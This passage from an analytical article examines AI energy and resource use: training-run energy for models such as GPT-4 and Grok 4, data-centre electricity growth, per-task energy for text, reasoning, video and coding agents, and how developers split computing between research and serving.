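The 0.27 is a performance ratio, which allows for chips running below their peak speed. The researchers estimated it from the 119 models for which both methods worked, after excluding 19 whose chips seemed to have run above their peak speed or below a tenth of it. Many of the excluded models were fine-tuned, and only one method counted the training of the original model. A line fitted the remaining 100 models closely. With a ratio of 0.20 the average carbon footprint rose by 10%, and with 0.35 it fell by 17%, but the trends stayed the same.

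They then converted GPU-hours into environmental impacts with a life-cycle assessment, which covers both manufacturing and using the hardware. To estimate energy use, they assumed that chips run at their maximum rated power, then added the energy used by the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead. They accounted for data centres becoming more efficient by lowering the overhead ratio (PUE) from 1.75 in 2010 to 1.2 from 2018 onwards. They also assigned each run a share of the impact of manufacturing its servers, assuming that a server lasts three years and is in use half the time. The results cover carbon emissions and metal depletion, but not water use or the disposal of old equipment.

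The worked example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The calculation starts from an estimate of 57 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. The servers would have used 27.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and the building another 5.4 GWh, for a total of 32.8 GWh. On the average American electricity mix, that would emit about 12,200 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. Manufacturing adds 3,300 tonnes, which brings the total to about 15,000. An outside estimate that counted only electricity gave 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, which is consistent with the 12,200 tonnes calculated here for electricity.

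Epoch AI has made a similar estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, whose training run was the largest in Epoch AI's records. Training took about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, 310 GWh of electricity and $490 million. Because xAI powered the data centre with natural gas, emissions came to about 150,000 tonnes.

The estimates of 32.8 GWh for GPT-4 and 310 GWh for Grok 4 suggest a ninefold increase in energy, but they rest on different methods. Epoch AI assumes that other data centre equipment roughly doubles the chips' power draw, even before cooling, and that average power is three-quarters of the peak. In Morand and colleagues' GPT-4 estimate, the other equipment adds only about a fifth. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, GPT-4's 57 million GPU-hours would have taken about 42 GWh, making the increase about 7.5-fold. Over the same 28 months, computing per run rose about 24-fold,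 from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Energy per operation therefore fell to about a third, but energy per run still rose more than sevenfold. These figures are rough because the inputs for Grok 4 come largely from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

Across the whole sample, Morand and colleagues found that energy per run rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Their regression implies growth of about 37% a year, or roughly 40-fold over 12 years. Individual models vary widely around this trend, and release date accounts for only 32% of the variation in the logarithm of energy use. Some developers still train notable models on a few chips.

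Growth of 37% a year is far slower than the near-tripling at the frontier. The sample includes many small models, and for the 30 models that developers built on existing ones, the estimates count only the additional training. The regression also allows for the wider spread among recent models, which normally means giving them less weight. Epoch AI found faster growth across all notable models, with power alone growing 1.8× a year. The evidence that energy use has risen is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

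### What the trend reveals about efficiency

Morand and colleagues argue that developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models instead of to save energy. Part of their evidence is that runs on more efficient chips used more energy. But chips became more efficient and runs became larger over the same years, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The developers with the most money also tend to buy the newest chips first. Comparing models from the same year and from developers with similar budgets would be more informative, but the study does not do this. It fairly describes the pattern as "consistent with rebound effect", but the pattern is equally consistent with growth that would have happened without the efficiency gains.

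Their evidence on software is weaker. They measure software efficiency as training FLOPs per parameter and expected the figure to fall as methods improved. It stayed level or rose, and they concluded that demand for better performance had outweighed the gains. But by the standard approximation, training a conventional model takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for every token, so their measure is just 6 times the number of training tokens.

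If a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training data, training uses the same amount of computing, but FLOPs per parameter double. By this measure, efficiency has fallen, even if the smaller model is better. Something like this happened when developers adopted Chinchilla scaling, which calls for smaller models and more data than the older rule did. They got better models from the same amount of computing, but their FLOPs per parameter rose.

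Well-known models show the same problem. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 took about 1.8 trillion FLOPs per parameter and LLaMA-65B about 8.5 trillion, so by this measure the newer model is almost five times less efficient. Yet Wu and colleagues reported that the smaller LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on various tasks with far less energy. The measure can also overstate efficiency. Google's Switch Transformer took only about a thirtieth as many FLOPs per parameter as GPT-3, mainly because most of its parameters are not used for any given token. Morand and colleagues also calculate energy per parameter, which they find nearly constant across model sizes. Neither measure holds model quality constant, so neither can show whether better methods have saved energy.

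The sample also favours runs in which efficiency gains went into better performance, because a developer who uses better methods to set a record is more likely to produce a notable model than one who uses them to reproduce last year's results cheaply. Missing data could bias the trend in the other direction. Nearly three-quarters of the notable models lack the information needed for an estimate, and if secretive companies trained the largest of them, true growth was faster than estimated. Morand and colleagues think the omissions are unlikely to change the exponential trend.

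The finding that energy per run has risen holds despite all of these objections. It does not depend on FLOPs per parameter or on any explanation of the increase, and it appears both in the broad sample and among the largest models. The two analyses both use Epoch AI's database, so they are not independent, but computing has grown so much more than chip efficiency that moderate errors in either figure would not reverse the result. The study does not show that software efficiency has stalled, or that there was a rebound effect, in which efficiency gains made the runs larger.

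Its statement that optimisation does "not mitigate" the impacts of training is also too strong. Training GPT-4 on 2013 chips would have taken many times as much energy, although perhaps no one would have trained it on them.

Morand and colleagues also tested whether cleaner electricity could offset the growth by recalculating emissions as if the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% a year from 2019. The carbon footprint per run still rose. If energy use per run had grown at their long-run rate of 37% a year, operational emissions would have stayed almost flat, since 1.37 × 0.75 is 1.03. The continued rise must therefore come from faster growth in energy use since 2019, from hardware manufacturing, or from both. Their carbon figures are less certain than their energy figures because they had to infer where developers trained each model. For BLOOM-176B, an open language model,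 they estimated 220 tonnes, while published figures are 50–80 tonnes.

### Falling costs for a fixed quality, rising costs for the largest model

The energy needed to train a model to a given quality falls while the energy used by the largest run rises. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given quality threefold a year. Epoch AI uses this as the central rate in its analysis of run lengths, within a range of 2× to 6×. Chips and number formats add a further 1.72×, and the largest run grows at the rate calculated above. Both columns start at 100.

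| Years later | Energy to train a model of the original quality | Energy to train the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 19 | 290 |
| 2 | 4 | 840 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2,400 |

Claims that AI training is becoming less expensive usually refer to the middle column, while claims that it is becoming more expensive usually refer to the right-hand column. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) makes both claims. It says that training and running a model at a given level of capability takes rapidly decreasing amounts of money and energy, but that much larger models outweigh the savings. The price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023 (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), though prices are a poor guide to energy use.

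OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its larger predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including coding and search. It very likely took less computing to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The saving came from post-training, the further training of a model after it has learned to predict text. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computing on this first phase as on post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason, which made extra post-training far more productive.

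In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on the first phase and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance by spending $20 million on the first phase and the same amount as before on post-training. The tenfold saving on the first phase is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

It is unclear whether GPT-5's training relied on a larger model. Epoch AI notes that developers could plausibly use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's computing total should then include the computing used for the larger one. Google's Gemini Flash certainly depends on a larger model, because it was made by distillation.

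How much of a large model's training energy should be counted towards a small model trained from it depends on what else the large model is used for. Suppose the large model takes 30 GWh to train and allows a developer to train a small model of nearly the same quality with 3 GWh. If the large model has no other use, the pair takes 33 GWh, and the developer has saved no training energy. If the large model is used to train ten small models, each one's share of the 30 GWh is 3 GWh, which brings its total training energy to 6 GWh. The energy figure for a small model's own training can therefore be accurate but omit most of the energy needed to produce it.

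The model trained with the most computing is also not always the best one. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computing, while computing for the largest runs grew 5× a year. On chips that had improved at the usual rate, three times the computing would take at most about 1.3 times GPT-4's energy, and possibly less energy than GPT-4 if the developer also adopted shorter number formats. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, despite the amount of computing used to train it. The near-tripling of energy per run therefore applies to the largest runs and may greatly overstate the growth for the most capable models of those years.

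Epoch AI expected the lull to be temporary because post-training was growing so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the computing budget. Tripling post-training would then take almost as much extra computing as tripling the whole budget.

These figures cover only the final training run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes into experiments, abandoned work and models that the companies never release. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers can also do far more large runs than before. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale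 training runs*, estimates that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of that size each month, and that one Microsoft site will be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

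## Has total electricity use risen while each query became cheaper?

Computing can grow a lot without using much more electricity. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of computing instances in the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold, while the data centres' electricity use rose only from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) a year. Eric Masanet and colleagues published this estimate in *Science* in 2020, and one of them, Jonathan Koomey, summarised the findings in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Electricity use has grown much faster since then, even though a simple query now needs less energy.

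### How data centres kept their electricity use almost flat

Energy per instance fell by about 20% a year, which almost exactly cancelled growth of 26% a year in the number of instances. Most of the saving came from running more work on each machine. The number of physical servers grew by only 30%, so the average server ran five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010. Average PUE, the measure of a building's energy overhead, fell by 25%. Together, these changes would have cut energy per instance by a factor of 6.7, but the actual factor was about 6.2 because computing equipment used around 8% more electricity per server.

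Some of these gains were possible only once. Many servers sat idle most of the time while still drawing power, and operators filled them with virtualisation, software that lets several virtual machines share one physical server. Servers that are already busy can't be made more efficient this way. The best data centres also have little left to gain from a lower PUE, though older sites still have room to improve. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, a summary by Google's chief sustainability officer, cites an industry survey with an average PUE of 1.54. Other gains recur, because each generation of chips lets a server do more work with the same electricity.

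The fall in PUE hid growth in the energy used by computing equipment. If total electricity use rose by 6% while PUE fell by 25%, that equipment must have used about 40% more. Storage drives, for example, used more than two and a half times as much energy in total, because capacity rose 26-fold while energy per terabyte fell almost tenfold.

Masanet and colleagues thought that further efficiency gains could keep electricity use roughly constant while computing doubled once more. At the pace of the 2010s, that doubling would have taken about three years, until around 2021.

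### Data-centre electricity use now

The IEA estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, more than twice the 2018 figure. The comparison with 2018 is rough because the two studies used different methods, but the difference is probably too large for method alone to explain. Data centre use grew 17% in 2025, far faster than worldwide electricity demand, which grew 3% according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres still use only slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity.

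AI-focused data centres, which have many servers with specialised AI chips, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA expects their consumption to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. On that basis, they accounted for about 50 TWh of the 70 TWh increase across all data centres that year, and consumption at other data centres rose by about 6%. This split is only a rough guide to AI's share, because other data centres also run some AI.

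The IEA projects that all data centres together will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. That requires growth of 14% a year, somewhat slower than in 2025. Growth at AI-focused sites would slow more sharply, from 50% to around 25% a year. The IEA expects shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections to limit construction in the next few years, and sees more room for faster growth after 2030.

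The IEA calculates electricity use from the number of servers manufacturers ship, so it doesn't have to guess how many queries people make, but its projection is sensitive to the supply of chips. In its central case, AI chip shipments rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. The IEA also models a case with the same demand for digital services but more efficient models and equipment, and cases with faster and slower adoption of AI.

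Newer figures from the research firm Gartner point to faster growth. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites Gartner's estimates that data centres used 447 TWh in 2025 and will use 565 TWh in 2026, an increase of 26%. Gartner expects AI-optimised servers to use 31% of the 2026 total, or about 175 TWh, and expects all data centres to use more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. Its 2025 estimate is 38 TWh below the IEA's, so even recent totals are uncertain, but both organisations find rapid growth.

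### More users, more queries and heavier queries

Growth in the amount of serving work has three parts:

work = users × queries per user × computing per query

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 1.5-fold in 2025. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Electricity use per user therefore roughly halved.

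These figures give only a rough estimate of how much each person's use has grown. If the energy for a fixed task fell tenfold, as the IEA says, and energy per user only halved, the average user must have received five times as much work. If energy per task fell threefold, the average user received only 1.5 times as much. Both calculations assume that all of the sites' electricity went to serving those users, although some of it goes to training and to other customers.

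The extra work per user could come from more queries, more computing per query or both, and AI providers publish little data that would separate them. Older figures from Meta offer some rare evidence. Wu and colleagues reported that the number of predictions Meta's models made each day had more than doubled in three years. The computing capacity for making them grew 2.5-fold in 18 months. If the number of predictions grew steadily and roughly doubled over the three years, it rose by a factor of about 1.4 in those 18 months, so capacity per prediction rose by a factor of about 1.8. Meta's recommendation models became 20 times larger between 2019 and 2021, which probably explains much of this increase.

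A person can type only so many questions and read only so many answers in a day. Agents loosen that limit because, as the IEA points out, they can keep running without a user waiting for a response, so computing can grow faster than the time people spend using AI.

### Energy by type of task

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy different tasks take. They ran 46 openly available models on two generations of Nvidia chips, with the kind of software that commercial services use. For each model, they varied the number of chips and the batch size (the number of requests handled together) and found the setting that used the least energy.

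On the newer chips, an ordinary text answer used 184 joules (0.05 Wh) on average. An answer to a problem that required reasoning used 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), 25 times as much. Most of the difference came from length, since the reasoning answers averaged 6,988 tokens and the ordinary ones 717, and the rest came from higher energy use per token.

Long answers use more energy per token because a model keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the chip's memory while it writes. A longer answer fills more of that memory, so the chip can handle fewer answers at once and uses less of its computing capacity. Chung and colleagues showed this with Qwen 3 32B, which can answer with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the maximum batch fell from 512 requests to 128 and energy per token doubled. The answers were also 11 times as long, so each one took 23 times as much energy.

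Generating one video used between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules (7 to 322 Wh). The highest figure came from a model that produced 129 frames in high definition. Frame count, resolution and the number of processing steps affected energy use at least as much as model size did. Even the least demanding video used as much energy as about 140 ordinary text answers.

The energy use of agents has been estimated but rarely measured. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, calls it "largely unexplored". Bahi's database, which collects 134 published estimates from 13 sources, gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent. The estimates for agents come from analysts who mostly multiplied token counts from usage logs by an assumed energy per token.

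Bahi adjusts the estimates to cover the whole server and the building's overhead, whereas Chung and colleagues measured only the GPUs:

| Task | GPU energy measured by Chung and colleagues | Server and building energy estimated by Bahi |
|---|---|---|
| Short text answer | 0.05 Wh | 0.34 Wh (range 0.16–0.99) |
| Reasoning answer | 1.3 Wh | 4.7 Wh (range 1.1–34) |
| Short video | 7–322 Wh | 124 Wh |
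| Coding-agent task | not measured | 150 Wh |

The two columns also cover different models, so their ratios are more useful than their absolute values. Bahi's figure for short answers is fairly reliable, because five independent estimates for leading chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. The figure for reasoning is less reliable, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

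An agent may also use more energy than a single call to a model to do the same job. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes an experiment by Panigrahy and Tyagi, who measured processor energy per goal achieved, including the energy spent on failed attempts. Because agents planned, coordinated and retried, they needed roughly four times the energy of a single call for each goal they achieved on the same tasks. They used less than a single call when they could use a tool, such as another program, instead of generating a long text.

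The fourfold figure is compatible with the far larger gap in the table because Panigrahy and Tyagi kept the tasks the same, while a coding agent is usually given a much bigger job than a chatbot. A programmer might otherwise have needed dozens of queries for that job, or an afternoon without AI. The agent would look wasteful if measured by energy per query, which is why *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* suggests measuring energy per successful task instead.

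A single text query can also use much more electricity if it includes a long document, even without reasoning or an agent. Bahi gives 2.9 Wh for a question about a document of about 10,000 tokens and 40 Wh for a question about a document of about 100,000 tokens, though the second figure is based on one estimate.

Newer hardware saves more energy on some tasks than on others. When Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 at equal response times, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy for language models, 15% less for images and only 4% less for video. If people switch from text to video, the average saving from new chips will therefore be smaller than the saving for text.

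### How a few heavy tasks can dominate the total

The table below shows an imaginary service that handles 1,000 tasks, using Bahi's energy estimates. The mix is invented, since providers don't publish theirs.

| Task | Number of tasks | Energy per task | Total energy | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text answer | 950 | 0.34 Wh | 323 Wh | 16% |
| Reasoning answer | 40 | 4.7 Wh | 188 Wh | 9% |
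| Short video | 1 | 124 Wh | 124 Wh | 6% |
| Coding-agent task | 9 | 150 Wh | 1,350 Wh | 68% |

The ten videos and agent tasks make up 1% of all tasks but use about three-quarters of the energy. Mean energy use is 2 Wh per task, and the median is 0.34 Wh.

Suppose engineers then halve the energy that every kind of task uses. The service still handles 1,000 tasks, but 50 of them are now agent tasks, which replace some of the short answers. The median falls to 0.17 Wh per task, while total energy use roughly doubles, from 1,985 to about 4,060 Wh.

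Short text queries probably account for little of the world's data-centre electricity. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, four times the number ChatGPT reportedly received in mid-2025, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a generous average of 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use. The IEA infers that companies must intend most of their planned capacity for other work, such as training, video, agents and business software. No company that has published its energy use per query has said how it will divide that capacity.

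Bahi gives a simple way to convert personal use into grid demand. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, their average demand is E ÷ 24 gigawatts. Ten short answers per person per day use 3.4 Wh, which gives a demand of 0.14 gigawatts. One coding-agent task per person per day gives 6.25 gigawatts, or about 55 TWh a year, more than a third of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Few people now delegate a coding task every day, so this illustrates how much the mix of short answers and agent tasks matters and is not a forecast.

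### What happened to electricity use at Meta

Even detailed internal company figures can leave it unclear how savings per unit of work affect total use. Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 that improvements to models, software, data centres and chips had reduced the power footprint of Meta's AI by an average of 20% every six months. If the amount of work stayed the same, four such reductions over two years would cut energy use by 59% (0.8⁴ leaves 41%). But they reported a reduction of only 28.5% over the whole two years, which is equivalent to about 8% every six months.

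Wu and colleagues describe the 28.5% reduction in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the text, they call it the "net effect" of the savings and continued infrastructure growth. Read literally, this means that total power fell to 71.5% of its original level while work grew by about 75%. But their graph compares "baseline" with "optimized" power, which suggests that the 28.5% is how much less power Meta used than it would have without the improvements. In the caption, they add that overall electricity demand for AI continued to rise. Their closing list of findings gives the reduction as 25.8%, probably because someone swapped two digits.

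The graph and its caption fit the rest of the paper better than the literal reading of the text. Meta's AI training capacity grew 2.9-fold in 18 months, and its inference capacity grew 2.5-fold. Savings of 20% every six months would reduce the energy per unit of work to 51% of its starting level over the same period. If capacity means the amount of work the machines can do, power use would have risen by 28–48%. If it means megawatts, power use would have risen far more. Neither rise is compatible with a 28.5% drop in total power.

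This reading doesn't explain why optimised power was only 28.5% below the baseline, when a 59% fall in unit energy should have put it 59% below. The baseline may already have included some of the improvements, or the savings may have applied to only part of the fleet. A large saving on one model, such as the 800-fold reduction for Meta's translation model, has a limited effect on a fleet that runs many others.

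It is safe to conclude that Meta's engineers substantially reduced the power needed for a given amount of AI work, and that the company's total electricity demand for AI still rose. The size of that rise is uncertain. It is also unclear what the 28.5% figure means, so it cannot be used to calculate rebound.

### Google's prompts and Google's electricity

Google's latest environmental report, published in June 2026, shows the company's fastest-ever growth in electricity use. Brandt puts the increase at 37% for 2025. RCR Wireless reports increases of 27% and 17% in the two previous years, so growth accelerated in the same period that Google cut the energy for a median Gemini text prompt 33-fold.

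Nearly all of this electricity goes to data centres. They used 14.4 TWh in 2020 and 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that they used about 42 TWh in 2025, more than double what they used in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

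Combining these totals directly with the saving per prompt would be a mistake, because Gemini's text prompts are probably a small part of what Google's data centres do. The data centres also run Google's search engine, YouTube and cloud services for other companies, and train new models. A 33-fold fall in energy per prompt and a 38% rise in total consumption would mean that the number of prompts had grown about 46-fold only if all the electricity went to Gemini prompts.

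New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. At the median of 0.24 Wh per text prompt, that would be enough for about 135 billion additional prompts a day, or 16 for every person on Earth. The mean is probably higher than the median, so the true number would be lower, but text prompts still cannot plausibly account for most of the growth.

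The saving on prompts also could not exceed the energy they had been using. If Gemini had received 1 billion prompts a day in May 2024, each taking the 8 Wh that Google's figures imply, they would have used 2.9 TWh a year. Eliminating all of that use would have offset only a quarter of the growth in 2025.

The two figures also cover different periods. Google calls its prompt study a "point-in-time analysis" that compares May 2024 with May 2025, so it covers little of the year in which electricity use rose by 37%. Google adds that energy per median prompt may change as it introduces new models and people use chatbots differently. According to RCR Wireless, Google said in the previous year's report that its growing electricity needs "aren't solely driven by AI".

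In the same environmental report, Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025 but its operational emissions fell by 2%, mainly because the company counts its purchases of clean energy when calculating emissions. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists emissions from purchased energy as 2.8 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent when those purchases are counted, and 15.1 million tonnes when calculated from the average carbon intensity of the local grids. Google's supply chain emissions, which include those from making servers and building data centres, rose by 25%.

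Google's computing per unit of electricity rose more than sixfold over five years. This figure covers all of its data centres, so it helps explain their total electricity use better than energy per prompt does. That total nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, so the amount of computing must have grown at least 17-fold if the two periods roughly coincide. At 2025 efficiency, the computing done in 2020 would have taken about 2.4 TWh instead of 14.4 TWh.

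## Which stages of a model's development and use take the most resources?

At Meta in 2022, serving models took more power than any other stage. At the companies that build leading language models, research and development has since taken about half or more of the computing, and final training runs have accounted for only a small part of that. The published breakdowns measure different things, including power capacity, energy, carbon and money, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

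### Serving and data at Meta

Wu and colleagues published three breakdowns, one of which divides the power capacity of all Meta's AI machines into about 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for serving. Power capacity is the most electricity the machines can draw. Shares of the energy they actually use may differ, because serving machines are less busy at some times of day and research machines are often idle between experiments.

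The other two breakdowns are for single models. A recommendation model, which ranks what people see in Meta's products, used 31% of its energy for data, 29% for experimentation and training, and 40% for serving. For a translation model, experimentation and training caused 35% of operational carbon emissions and serving caused 65%. Meta's recommendation models had a more even split between training and serving, partly because Meta keeps updating them with recent data while they are in use.

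The data stage can use more energy than training because a recommendation model does fairly little arithmetic on each record but needs a huge number of records. Machines have to store the records, read them, convert them into a form the model can use and deliver them fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. Meta's training data for recommendations had reached exabytes, or millions of terabytes. Over two years, the data for two of these models grew 2.4-fold and 1.9-fold, and the rate at which the system had to deliver data grew 3.2-fold. Retraining a model means reading data again, so frequent retraining raises the energy used for data as well as for training.

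Text for language models takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, 4 trillion tokens take up about 16 terabytes, which fits on a single server. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on this text takes about 42 billion FLOPs per token, so storage is a negligible part of the total resources used.

### Experiments and final runs in language models

Few developers publish how much energy they use before the final training run. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports this for OLMo, a series of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In each run, the researchers logged the GPUs' power use on one server several times a second and scaled the result up to all the servers.

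Before the final runs, the institute carried out 813 development runs to choose settings, compare mixtures of training data and make training more stable. These used 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) and emitted 159 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. The final runs used 913 MWh and emitted 312 tonnes. Development therefore used about a third of the combined energy.

Development took a much larger share for the next generation, Olmo 3. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report that it took 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for development and the final runs combined. They give the earlier share as about 50%, but that figure compares development with the final runs alone. As a share of combined GPU-hours, the earlier figure was 41%.

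They attribute the increase to a longer training process. After learning to predict text, Olmo 3 went through several further phases, including training on selected data, on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Each phase needed its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in the first phase, where the final run is very large. It took more than 91% in all the post-training phases, where final runs are small and researchers try many versions.

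Commercial developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development (R&D) spending on computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They took R&D spending from press reports for OpenAI and from stock-market filings for the two Chinese companies, and estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOPs, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them.

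MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving the whole Hailuo family out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. A developer that can copy what works elsewhere might need fewer experiments and have more of its budget left for final runs, but three companies are too few to test this.

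These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOPs are probably less uneven. Experiments tend to use GPUs less fully than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Morrison and colleagues (2026) appear to be mistaken in concluding that counting FLOPs would widen the gap.

### When serving overtakes training

The split between training and serving also depends on how long a model stays in use. Wu and colleagues counted serving emissions only over the period that offline training took. Serving would account for a larger share of emissions for a popular model that stays in use longer.

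By the standard approximation, training takes three times as much computing per token as serving, whatever the size of the model. Serving therefore uses as much computing in total as training did once a model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. OLMo 2 7B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, would reach this point after serving 12 trillion, or about 27 billion requests of 450 tokens each.

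Morrison and colleagues tested this in 2025 by running the model on one H100 chip with real chat prompts of about that length. When all the requests arrived at once, so that the chip could process many together, serving would have matched the final run's emissions after 21 billion requests, fairly close to the approximation. When requests arrived once a second, it would have taken only about 1 billion, because a chip that handles only a few requests at a time uses far more energy on each. At ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion queries a day in mid-2025, even 21 billion requests would take less than nine days.

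This comparison leaves out everything before the final run. Olmo 3's experiments, synthetic data generation and final runs together used about six times as much energy as the final runs alone, so including all three would raise the break-even point about sixfold.

### How AI companies divide their computing

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving models to users. Only about $0.5 billion of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of models it released. On these figures, experiments and other research took about 66% of the total, final training runs 7% and serving 26%.

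The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years", at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for 2024. The cost of GPT-4.5's final training run is also uncertain, because it may have used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The serving figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

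By 2025, OpenAI was splitting its computing about evenly between R&D and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts projected R&D spending that year at around $9 billion, so serving must have cost about the same, which is five times as much as in 2024.

Annual figures like these understate serving's share of spending when a company is growing quickly, because much of this year's research goes into models that people will use next year. Comparing OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 with its serving spending in 2025 gives about 36% for R&D and 64% for serving, almost the same as the split for Meta's translation model. This correction is rough, since OpenAI developed some of the models it served in 2025 in that same year.

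Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have moved in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving, so serving took about 40% of the total. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, most of the company's computing went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Serving's share apparently fell even though Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier. Its total computing and infrastructure costs grew less than fourfold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a company uses for serving.

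The table brings the main breakdowns together. "Research" covers experiments, final runs and other R&D wherever the source does not separate them.

| What the figures cover | Measure | Breakdown | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Meta's AI, 2022 | Power capacity | Experimentation 10%, training 20%, serving 70% | Data, hardware manufacture |
| One Meta recommendation model, 2022 | Energy | Data 31%, experimentation and training 29%, serving 40% | Hardware manufacture |
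| Meta's translation model, 2022 | Operational carbon | Experimentation and training 35%, serving 65% | Data, hardware manufacture |
| OLMo models, 2025 | Energy | Experiments 33%, final runs 67% | Serving, most non-GPU equipment, hardware manufacture |
| Olmo 3, 2026 | Operational and embodied carbon | Synthetic data 16%, experiments 65%, final runs 15%, hardware manufacture 4% | Serving |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Money | Experiments and other research 66%, final runs 7%, serving 26% | Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models |
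| OpenAI, 2025 | Computing | Research about 50%, serving about 50% | Split between experiments and final runs |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Money | Research 60%, serving 40% | Split between experiments and final runs |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Money | Research more than half, serving less than a third | Split between experiments and final runs |

None of these companies represents the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. By its estimates, the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) together had about 3.5 times OpenAI's computing capacity, which would be 35–53% of the world total.

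Industry-wide estimates suggest that inference uses far more resources than any other stage. *AI Inference Consumes 80-90% Energy, Driving Industry Collaboration* (Hart, 2026) cites a report from the United Nations University's water and environment institute that attributes 80–90% of AI's energy use to inference. According to *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026), Positron AI estimates that inference makes up two-thirds of AI workloads, but the company sells inference servers and so has an interest in a high figure.

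The way developers divide their computing gives a rough check on estimates of serving's share. If all five leading developers used half of their computing for R&D, like OpenAI, that would take 18–26% of the world's AI computing. Serving could then take at most 74–82%, even if nobody else trained a model. An estimate of two-thirds is therefore possible, but 80–90% looks too high as a share of computing. It could be closer to the truth as a share of energy, because research chips spend more time idle and draw less power then.

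### Training that includes serving

Training and serving have become harder to separate because developers now run models extensively while building them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, which is the same computation as answering users. A program then checks the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

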